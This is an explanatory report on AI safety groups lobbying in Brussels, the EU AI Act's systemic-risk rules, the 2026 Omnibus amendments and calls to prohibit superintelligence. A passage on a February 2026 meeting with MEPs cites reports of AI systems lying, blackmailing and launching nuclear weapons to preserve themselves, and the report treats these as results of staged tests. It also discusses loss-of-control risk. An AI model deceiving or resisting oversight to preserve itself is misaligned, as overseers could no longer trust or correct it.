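# AI safety groups in Brussels and the case for limits on frontier AI and superintelligence

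## The five groups, the EU's rules for the most capable models, and the competitiveness agenda

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The chapter places extra duties on companies whose models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

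Five AI safety organisations want the EU to restrict the most capable AI models: the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, CeSIA, ControlAI and PauseAI. Between them, they call for the EU to keep and enforce its existing rules and for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Both demands conflict with the EU's competitiveness agenda, a programme to raise growth partly by simplifying regulation. The programme extended to the AI Act in 2026.

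### The groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its best-known donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. FLI has policy staff in Brussels and runs a widely used website with the text of the AI Act. It also organised the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

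The Future Society, another non-profit, began at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2014 and now works from the United States and Brussels. In the EU, it works mostly on the details of the AI Act, namely how to supervise model companies and what to ask of them.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, or CeSIA, opened in Paris in March 2024. Shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it had eight employees, and its funders included Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Erasmus+, a European Commission programme, paid for some of its training camps. CeSIA contributed to drafting the EU's Code of Practice for model companies. It also published an op-ed, supported by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calling for "red lines" that AI must not cross.

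ControlAI is a campaign organisation based in London. It reports on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. Germany is the only EU member state on that list, and the European Parliament is not on it.

PauseAI is a protest movement that relies heavily on volunteers. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in 2023, and it held its first protest that May outside Microsoft's office in Brussels.

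"Brussels" describes the five groups only loosely. FLI and The Future Society have people in the city. CeSIA works on EU files from Paris, PauseAI comes to demonstrate, and the lawmakers ControlAI counts sit in national parliaments.

### Risky uses and risky models

The AI Act has two categories with confusingly similar names, and it is easy to misread the events of 2026 by mixing them up.

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product somebody builds around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around OpenAI's GPT models. The label "high-risk" applies to systems and depends on what they are for. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* lists the main areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. A fairly simple program that ranks job applicants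 can therefore be high-risk. So can AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device.

"Systemic risk" applies to models and depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it is used. The legal definition, which FLI reproduces on the *Article 55* page of its website artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties the term to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and to harms that can spread at scale through the products built on them.

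Since nobody can measure "high-impact capabilities" directly, the law uses computing power as a proxy. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. This is a hundred times the 10^23 threshold at which the European Commission's guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose. In an early Q&A, the Commission said that a handful of companies were building models with systemic risk.

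According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company has two weeks to notify the Commission if its model crosses the threshold or is going to. The company may argue in that notice that its model is not one of the most advanced. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a failed argument does not delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must update the threshold when changes in technology make it obsolete.

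### What the companies have to do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must also give the businesses that build on the model enough information to understand it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

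Article 55 adds the systemic-risk rules. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware behind it against theft and misuse.

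In practice, the risks that count as systemic are fairly close to those that worry the five groups. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples offensive hacking, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, loss of control, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. EU law therefore already requires companies to assess the possibility of AI acting outside human control, which critics often treat as speculative.

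The articles are short, and most of the practical detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet their duties, while other companies have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The AI Office promised signatories some leniency in the first year, when it would treat incomplete implementation as good faith.

These rules set conditions on providers (Articles 53 and 55) but do not limit how capable a model may be. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption fits a bit awkwardly with the rest of the Act, because the Commission wants to hear about a model with systemic risk while it is still in training, and counts a model as "on the market" if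 the company uses it internally for processes essential to a service it sells. Still, a ban on developing superintelligence would go beyond what the Act contains.

### The powers since August 2026

The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), written by lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, the Office may now request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk. In serious cases it may request that the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

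It may also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. It can fine a company solely for refusing access or answering a request inaccurately.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, however, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has also said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", meaning talks with the company, and to keep its formal powers in reserve. The WSGR Data Advisor lawyers say it is difficult to predict how it will use those powers.

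### Draghi's diagnosis

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, delivered a report to the Commission called *The Future of European Competitiveness*. Draghi attributes Europe's slow productivity growth largely to weakness in technology. He blames regulation in part, along with scarce risk capital, high energy prices and a single market that is still fragmented, and he calls for roughly €750 to 800 billion a year in extra investment.

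The report is blunt about regulation, though. Draghi counts about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argues that many of the laws are precautionary, dictating business practices in advance to guard against risks that may never materialize. One of his examples is the AI Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models, which he notes some state-of-the-art models already exceed. This is an odd criticism, because the threshold is meant to catch state-of-the-art models. Still, by including it, Draghi identified the systemic-risk rules as possible overregulation from the start.

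A year later, in a September 2025 speech, Draghi shifted his criticism to the Act's next stage, the rules for high-risk systems, and called for a pause until the drawbacks were better understood. By then the Commission was turning the competitiveness agenda into legislation through "omnibus" packages, which each amend several laws at once. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, counts ten of them since February 2025.

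### The Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus) started with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies would need for the high-risk rules were late, and so were many of the national authorities. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission wanted those rules to start only after it had confirmed that the means of complying were available.

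Parliament preferred fixed dates. In March 2026 its two lead committees backed them by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which produce sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

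The abstentions show less opposition to deregulation than they seem to. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the conservative ECR group abstained because the text did not simplify enough, and that the liberal Renew group and two far-right groups shared the complaint. By contrast, the Greens and The Left thought the EU had given in to pressure by reopening the Act at all.

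The Council, which represents the member states, approved the law on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the first high-risk rules would have started.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of model providers, including the systemic-risk rules | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
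| AI Office's enforcement powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Compliance of models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed areas such as employment or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
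| Ban on nudifier systems and on AI-made child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also takes machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, narrows the definition of a safety component, softens the duty to train staff in AI, and extends relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

The new ban shows that the EU can add a prohibition to the Act within months when it wants to. But it is a weaker precedent for banning superintelligence than it may seem, because it forbids selling or using certain systems, while the superintelligence demand is aimed at development. The preamble to the Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specifies that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

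The Omnibus changed one paragraph of the chapter on general-purpose models. Article 56(6) used to let the Commission give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal legal act. The Commission no longer has that power, and must instead assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result. The Code of Practice remains usable as before.

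The Omnibus leaves the rest of the chapter unchanged, including the 10^25 threshold, the duty to notify and the systemic-risk rules. It also leaves the articles on supervising and fining model providers as they were. The AI Act Service Desk marks the Omnibus's amendments in its official text, and it marks none in Article 51.

Some changes elsewhere in the Act do affect the same companies. A firm that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must now agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's maker, and can be fined if it doesn't. Providers and deployers of models may, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. On paper, the Omnibus also slightly strengthens the AI Office, which enforces the systemic-risk rules. The Office becomes the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model,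 and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For those systems, it can inspect premises and impose daily penalties. The Office is also promised "adequate resources", but without a figure and subject to the normal budget procedure.

The opposition to the deal also shows that the model rules largely escaped change. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper coordinated by the digital-rights network EDRi, nine rights organisations urged Parliament in June 2026 to reject the deal. The paper covers ten areas of concern, but the duties of model providers are not among them. Its broader objection is that the EU reopened a law before the main parts had begun to apply, and without a robust impact assessment. EDRi argues that this teaches industry that any safeguard can be renegotiated until the day it takes effect. The systemic-risk rules were already in effect, which may have helped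 them. But EDRi expects the EU to take the same approach in the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of its digital laws.

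## The case for keeping and enforcing the systemic-risk rules

The Omnibus left the systemic-risk rules unchanged, but in 2025 that outcome was far from certain. Large companies asked the EU to pause the rules, and a tech lobby asked it to apply them to fewer models. The Future Society, CeSIA and FLI want the EU to keep the rules and use its full powers when a company breaks them. Most of what they wrote in 2026 is about enforcement.

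### The calls for a pause and a higher threshold

On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties on model providers began, the heads of more than 40 large European companies wrote to the Commission asking it to pause the rules for two years. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which represents 110 companies, organised the letter. The signatory companies included Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, according to CGTN (2025), citing the Financial Times. The executives warned that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness in AI. Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised "grace period"* reports that they wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models.

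The executives had some reason to complain on that date, since the Code of Practice had been due in May and was still about a week from publication. Laura Caroli and FLI's Risto Uuk (2025) answered them on 10 July in *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. They blamed the delay partly on criticism from US tech companies and the Trump administration. If they are right, industry was asking for more time because of a delay it had helped to cause, although the companies asking were European and the critics were American.

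The Commission declined to offer a general grace period, and the model duties began on schedule. The companies later got a delay of 12 to 16 months on the high-risk rules through the Omnibus.

When the Commission published the Omnibus proposal in November 2025, the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules. But it complained that the Commission had missed the chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic risk (Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). CCIA gave no new figure there, but a tenfold increase, from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, is a useful one to test.

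A common rule of thumb puts a model's training compute at about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, plus another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

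6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the current threshold, so the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. That presumption would not apply under a 10^26 threshold. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens now reaches the threshold at about 110 billion parameters, but would need about 1.1 trillion to reach the higher one.

The Commission could still designate the smaller model individually, but it would have to find the model and make the case itself, whereas today that burden is on the company.

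CCIA is right that a fixed threshold goes out of date. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross 10^25, including some that are well behind the best. But training methods also improve, so developers can build more capable models with the same amount of computing, which is a reason to leave the threshold alone or even lower it. The Act already requires the Commission to update an obsolete threshold and lets companies contest individual cases, so the EU didn't need the Omnibus to fix this.

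### The letters of 2025

Defenders of the rules worried about the Code of Practice well before the chief executives wrote their letter. The Act's articles on model providers are so short that a weak Code could leave them with little effect, even if the law itself stayed the same.

In March 2025, civil society groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to complain about the Code's third draft (*Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025, on the website of the digital-rights organisation CDT). The drafters had moved risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of voluntary measures, along with the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

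On 25 June, more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two Nobel laureates, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They accused major providers of having "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", as quoted in *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* by CAIDP, a policy centre that took part in the Code's plenary. They asked for mandatory third-party testing and a staff of 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit.

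They also argued that weak rules for model providers shift the compliance burden to startups and smaller firms. This is plausible, because a startup that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model has legal duties of its own but can't retrain the model or inspect how the developer tested it.

Some critics also objected to the drafting process. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write that the process began in September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants in four working groups. Near the end, they write, the Commission gave privileged access to a few leading US companies.

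The Future Society signed a broader letter on 9 July 2025. ECNL, which works on the law governing non-profits, drafted it with CDT Europe, the consumer organisation BEUC and EDRi, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act*. The full text, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), lists 43 organisations and nine individuals. The Future Society is the only one of the five AI safety groups on the list.

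The signatories opposed any delay or reopening of the Act, four months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. They held industry mainly responsible for the late technical standards, so they considered it "especially regrettable" that companies cited the lateness as a reason for delay. They also wanted the Commission to set up the Advisory Forum, the body through which civil society and business are supposed to advise on the Act, and this has since happened. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum held its second meeting in November 2026 and elected an official of CDT Europe as one of its two chairs.

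Most of the signatories were rights and consumer organisations, so the letter is better evidence of an alliance than of a shared view of AI. A consumer group and an AI safety group can both oppose reopening the Act but care about different parts of it.

The Code that came out of this fight has wide but not universal support. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

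### Reactions to the Omnibus

CeSIA publicly opposed the Omnibus proposal. Its main objection in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* ("Who benefits from simplifying the rules?"), a newsletter published shortly after the proposal, was that AI providers would decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. They could exempt a system without recording the decision in the EU's public database.

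The charge was accurate about the database but a little misleading about the exemption. The original Act already let a provider decide that a system in one of the listed areas was not high-risk, for example because it performed only a narrow procedural task, but the provider then had to register the system. The Commission proposed to keep the exemption and drop the registration requirement.

Parliament and the Council both disagreed and put registration back into their negotiating positions. EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), an open letter from April, welcomed this. Since both institutions had to agree on the final text, the adopted law very probably requires registration too. But in both positions, the provider no longer had to enter its reason for the exemption or the countries where it sells the system. This is a real loss, because outsiders would most want to check the reason.

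CeSIA's other main argument was about the high-risk delay, which the Commission justified by pointing out that technical standards were late. CeSIA replied that Article 41 of the Act let the Commission write temporary "common specifications" to fill the gap, and that the Commission had kept quiet about this option. The objection is good, although the Commission would have had to start early because such specifications also take time to write. CeSIA also feared, as EDRi did, that one concession would encourage requests for more.

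None of these objections concerns the systemic-risk rules. CeSIA blurred the difference by saying the proposal would substantially loosen the rules on generative AI. It then discussed high-risk systems in fields such as policing, justice, biometrics and civil aviation, and many of those systems aren't generative.

One can support delaying the high-risk rules and still want the systemic-risk rules fully enforced. The high-risk rules affect many ordinary businesses, including small firms that sell recruitment software, while the systemic-risk rules affect a handful of companies with very large budgets. Late product standards are not a reason to delay enforcement against those companies.

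The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* summarises, without taking a side, the negotiating position on the Omnibus that Parliament adopted by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The same issue includes an overview by FLI's Eliška Andrš of how the EU can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Andrš notes that others can bring problems to the Commission's attention. National authorities can ask it to act, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk.

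### The comparison with aviation

CeSIA published its most developed argument about the model rules, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), in July 2026. It begins with CS-25, the European standard for aeroplanes with a take-off weight above 5,700 kg. The 1,389-page standard requires any failure that could bring down the aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. A plane that flew continuously would suffer such a failure less than once in 114,000 years.

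Before the aircraft enters service, the manufacturer also has to convince the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, which checks that the aircraft complies and has its own pilots take part in the test flights.

The AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess their own risks, and no independent body has to evaluate a model before its release. CeSIA adds that developers judge the results against their own thresholds of acceptable risk. The Code of Practice largely confirms this, since signatories describe their own criteria for accepting a risk, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code provides for outside evaluators, with exceptions, but it is voluntary. The AI Office can evaluate models itself but does not have to evaluate every one.

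The comparison with aviation is a good argument about who should check AI models. Airline passengers don't have to trust a manufacturer's opinion of its aircraft, and it is hard to see why the public should have to trust an AI developer's opinion of its model.

The comparison with aviation works less well as an argument about the standard itself. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a hydraulic pump from tests and decades of flights, and combine these estimates into a figure for the whole aircraft. Nobody has comparable data on how often a new AI model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. An independent evaluator would face the same gap in knowledge as the developer, though it would have less incentive to ignore problems. CeSIA also overstates its case when it presents self-assessment as the reason AI incidents happen daily. Independent tests might prevent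 some of them, but CeSIA offers no evidence on how many.

The argument also supports a stricter law than the one the EU has. Certification before release would be a new duty, and CeSIA calls the present obligations minimal. In the same text, CeSIA makes the more modest request that the Commission use the powers it was about to receive.

### The letter of July 2026

CeSIA, six other European organisations and a group of researchers and politicians had made that request in an open letter to von der Leyen on 9 July 2026. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. CERNAI, a University of Pavia research centre whose director also signed, says the letter was addressed to Virkkunen too and called for full use of the powers over models with systemic risk.

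The signatories, quoted by Soares, wanted the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the credibility of the whole regime depends on penalties in appropriate cases. They also urged the Commission to act as soon as concerns arise, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The organisers timed the letter to put their view on record before the first decisions. SaferAI, another AI safety organisation, helped to organise it, and its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She suggested that the AI Office concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and perhaps start with cyber risks. But she warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control merely because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

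This differs from the approach the AI Office had announced. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* summarises the Office's plan to continue its technical compliance dialogues with companies after August and, if anything, to intensify them. A company may share more with a regulator that isn't preparing a fine, but it has little reason to make expensive changes if it expects nothing worse than talks. The signatories were mainly worried about this lack of incentive.

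The Commission also has a political reason for caution. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Most of the companies with systemic-risk models are American, so a first fine under the AI Act could provoke a similar reaction.

### The letter of November 2026

By November the AI Office had its powers, and The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain wrote to the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government. Russell signed again, as did two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. The signatories argued that systemic risk had changed drastically during the year, citing new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems had attacked European IT systems.

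According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the signatories' first demand is full enforcement of the Act and the Code. The Commission had already sent information requests to companies, and the signatories want it to be ready to use the rest of the "escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

The Commission, not the European Council, enforces the systemic-risk rules. National leaders can offer the Commission money and political backing, which it would need if it confronted an American company.

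Their second demand is that the EU build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, for example about computing power and evaluation results. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model described above reported 4 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion. The formula would then give 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the compute threshold, and the model would appear to fall outside the systemic-risk rules. An official who saw only the company's figures could not tell that the token count was wrong. The AI Office can fine companies for inaccurate answers, but that power is of little use unless its staff can detect them.

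This seems the strongest of the letter's demands. It would impose no new duties on companies, and it would be useful whether the AI Office preferred talks or fines. It would also address part of CeSIA's complaint about self-assessment without requiring a full certification system.

The third demand is for the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU has already backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatory countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. But the US opposes international regulation of AI, and a board without the US would have little direct influence over most leading developers.

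In the same month, several of those developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed President Macron's voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a commitment to shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA responded that the Call lacked teeth. CeSIA likewise wants an authority to check what companies have promised under the AI Act.

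### The Future of Life Institute on procedure

On 19 November 2026, Uuk and Andrš published the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, a response to the Commission's draft rules for its own investigations.

The draft covers AI systems but not the AI Office's cases against providers of general-purpose models. Some companies develop both, so a case about a chatbot could involve the same developer as a case about the model behind it.

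Uuk and Andrš broadly support the draft. They approve of its safeguards for access to the file, meaning the evidence the Commission has collected, and of its limitation periods, which set how long the Commission has to act. They recommend equal treatment on procedural time limits and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. That protection could matter a lot, because much of the evidence about a developer's conduct is held by the company or its business partners, and people who risk their jobs or contracts by talking to the Commission may keep quiet.

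## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

FLI, PauseAI and ControlAI consider rules without a limit on capability inadequate for superintelligence. They want governments to prohibit its development.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 with the support of hundreds of public figures, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". In March 2023, FLI had asked for a milder measure, a six-month halt on AI training, but AI companies ignored it.

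The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, requires only that it outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The difference could matter a lot in a law, because an AI that beat every human at mathematics, programming and persuasion but managed long projects poorly might meet only the second definition.

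The Statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. European signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; the Swedish disarmament campaigner Beatrice Fihn; and the actor Stephen Fry. The announcement names no serving EU politician.

FLI sets no test for either condition, leaving open who would declare a scientific consensus, how large a majority counts as strong buy-in, and whether the public in question is one country's or the world's. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description fits the first condition, which works rather like a licence, but not the second, because a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe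 would remain illegal if the public didn't want it.

FLI's evidence on public opinion is a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, since people can reject unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first. The poll also doesn't measure European opinion.

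### The argument step by step

Advocates of a prohibition begin by pointing out that many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within about a decade.

FLI's announcement also cites leading experts who warn that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, wants scientists to first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through their own behaviour or malicious use.

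The third step is that the harm could be permanent. The usual way to regulate a dangerous product is to let companies sell it, punish them when it causes harm and tighten the rules. This works only if someone can still punish them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that fines, liability and even criminal penalties cannot undo an irreversible loss of human control. The same objection applies to the AI Act's fine of 3% of turnover.

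The advocates conclude that builders should have to prove safety in advance. The OECD.AI essay compares this with nuclear power, where an operator must show that the probability of failure is extremely low before starting the plant. The regulator doesn't relax this standard if the operator doesn't know how to meet it.

Some signatories add that the world can do without superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary" and wants companies to build controllable tools instead, such as medical ones. If he is right, people would lose little from a ban. But tools are hard to separate from superintelligence, because companies now create many of their tools by making one general model more capable.

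The argument depends mostly on the claim about control. If researchers found a reliable method of control, the first condition would be nearly met, and the case for a ban would depend mostly on public consent. But they would have to show that the method was reliable without building the system it is meant to control. They could test it on weaker models and extrapolate, but a cautious scientist could always reject the extrapolation. The ban might well be permanent in practice. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on how likely the catastrophe is. Russell gave the European Parliament some figures on this in February 2026.

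### PauseAI at the European Parliament

PauseAI held a meeting with members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in Brussels late that month. What follows is based on its own account, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

Russell told the MEPs that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control" and that this might be remembered as government's biggest moral failure. He cited AI systems that had been willing to lie, blackmail and launch nuclear weapons to preserve themselves. PauseAI's account gives no details of these cases. Such results usually come from staged tests, which are better evidence of what models may attempt than of what they can achieve.

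Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, asked the MEPs to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. He said that most researchers at the leading companies expect AI to be able to do every intellectual task a human can within two to five years, and he added that such AI could develop better AI. He called the AI Act important but said it "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to superintelligence. He also argued that Europe's role in making advanced chips gives it leverage.

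The MEPs agreed more readily about the danger than about the remedy:

- Ondřej Kolář said that "something terrible might happen" without regulation of the pace of development, and called AI "a great servant but a terrible master".
- Saskia Bricmont said that political momentum was gathering towards a moratorium on AI development, and proposed working with the companies' chief executives on a framework.
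- Brando Benifei called loss of control a real threat that "we need to deal with".
- Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, wanted a global approach and thought the EU could influence it.

Bricmont came closest to PauseAI's position, but even she described a trend and did not commit to a ban. Benifei said that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects AI to replace 60% of roles in advanced economies. But the IMF estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs there, and roughly half of those could benefit.

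Afterwards, about 100 people demonstrated outside the Parliament. That is a small crowd for Brussels, but PauseAI expected only slightly more at its London protest that Saturday, which it billed as its largest ever.

### Russell's figures

Russell said that "most experts" put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which the chance of death is one in six, or about 17%.

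The largest published survey of AI researchers found lower figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at or above 10%, which is the bottom of Russell's range.

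There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation. The survey question was about future AI in general, while Russell assumed that somebody had already built superintelligence, and the same researcher could reasonably give a higher figure for that case. The survey also dates from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

His other figure is harder to defend. He said that eight out of ten top AI researchers are convinced that artificial general intelligence will lead to a loss of control, but PauseAI names no source. When Grace and colleagues asked about humans failing to control advanced AI and this causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 10%. If "top" means ten famous names, the claim could be true, but it would be little evidence of what researchers across the field believe.

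PauseAI compares these numbers with the probability of a nuclear meltdown, which it puts at one in ten million without saying over what period. That can't be the historical rate. Five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. The main point still holds, because no regulator would license a power station with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

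### From a speech to a resolution

EU politicians took up parts of the argument later in 2026. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced that the EU would bring the leading US AI companies together to discuss the risks, as Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address* that the discussion would cover how public authorities can help companies with this pacing. This falls far short of a prohibition, because the companies would still decide what to build.

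Von der Leyen was echoing an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In a plenary debate on 22 October, the Green MEP Alexandra Geese objected that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes broad support in that debate for international cooperation, including with the US and China. Sergey Lagodinsky, also a Green, proposed a binding "strategic AI restraint treaty" like those for arms control. The German conservative Axel Voss wanted an inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with mandatory tests before AI systems reach the market. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP who had helped steer the Omnibus through Parliament, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" when European developers were falling behind.

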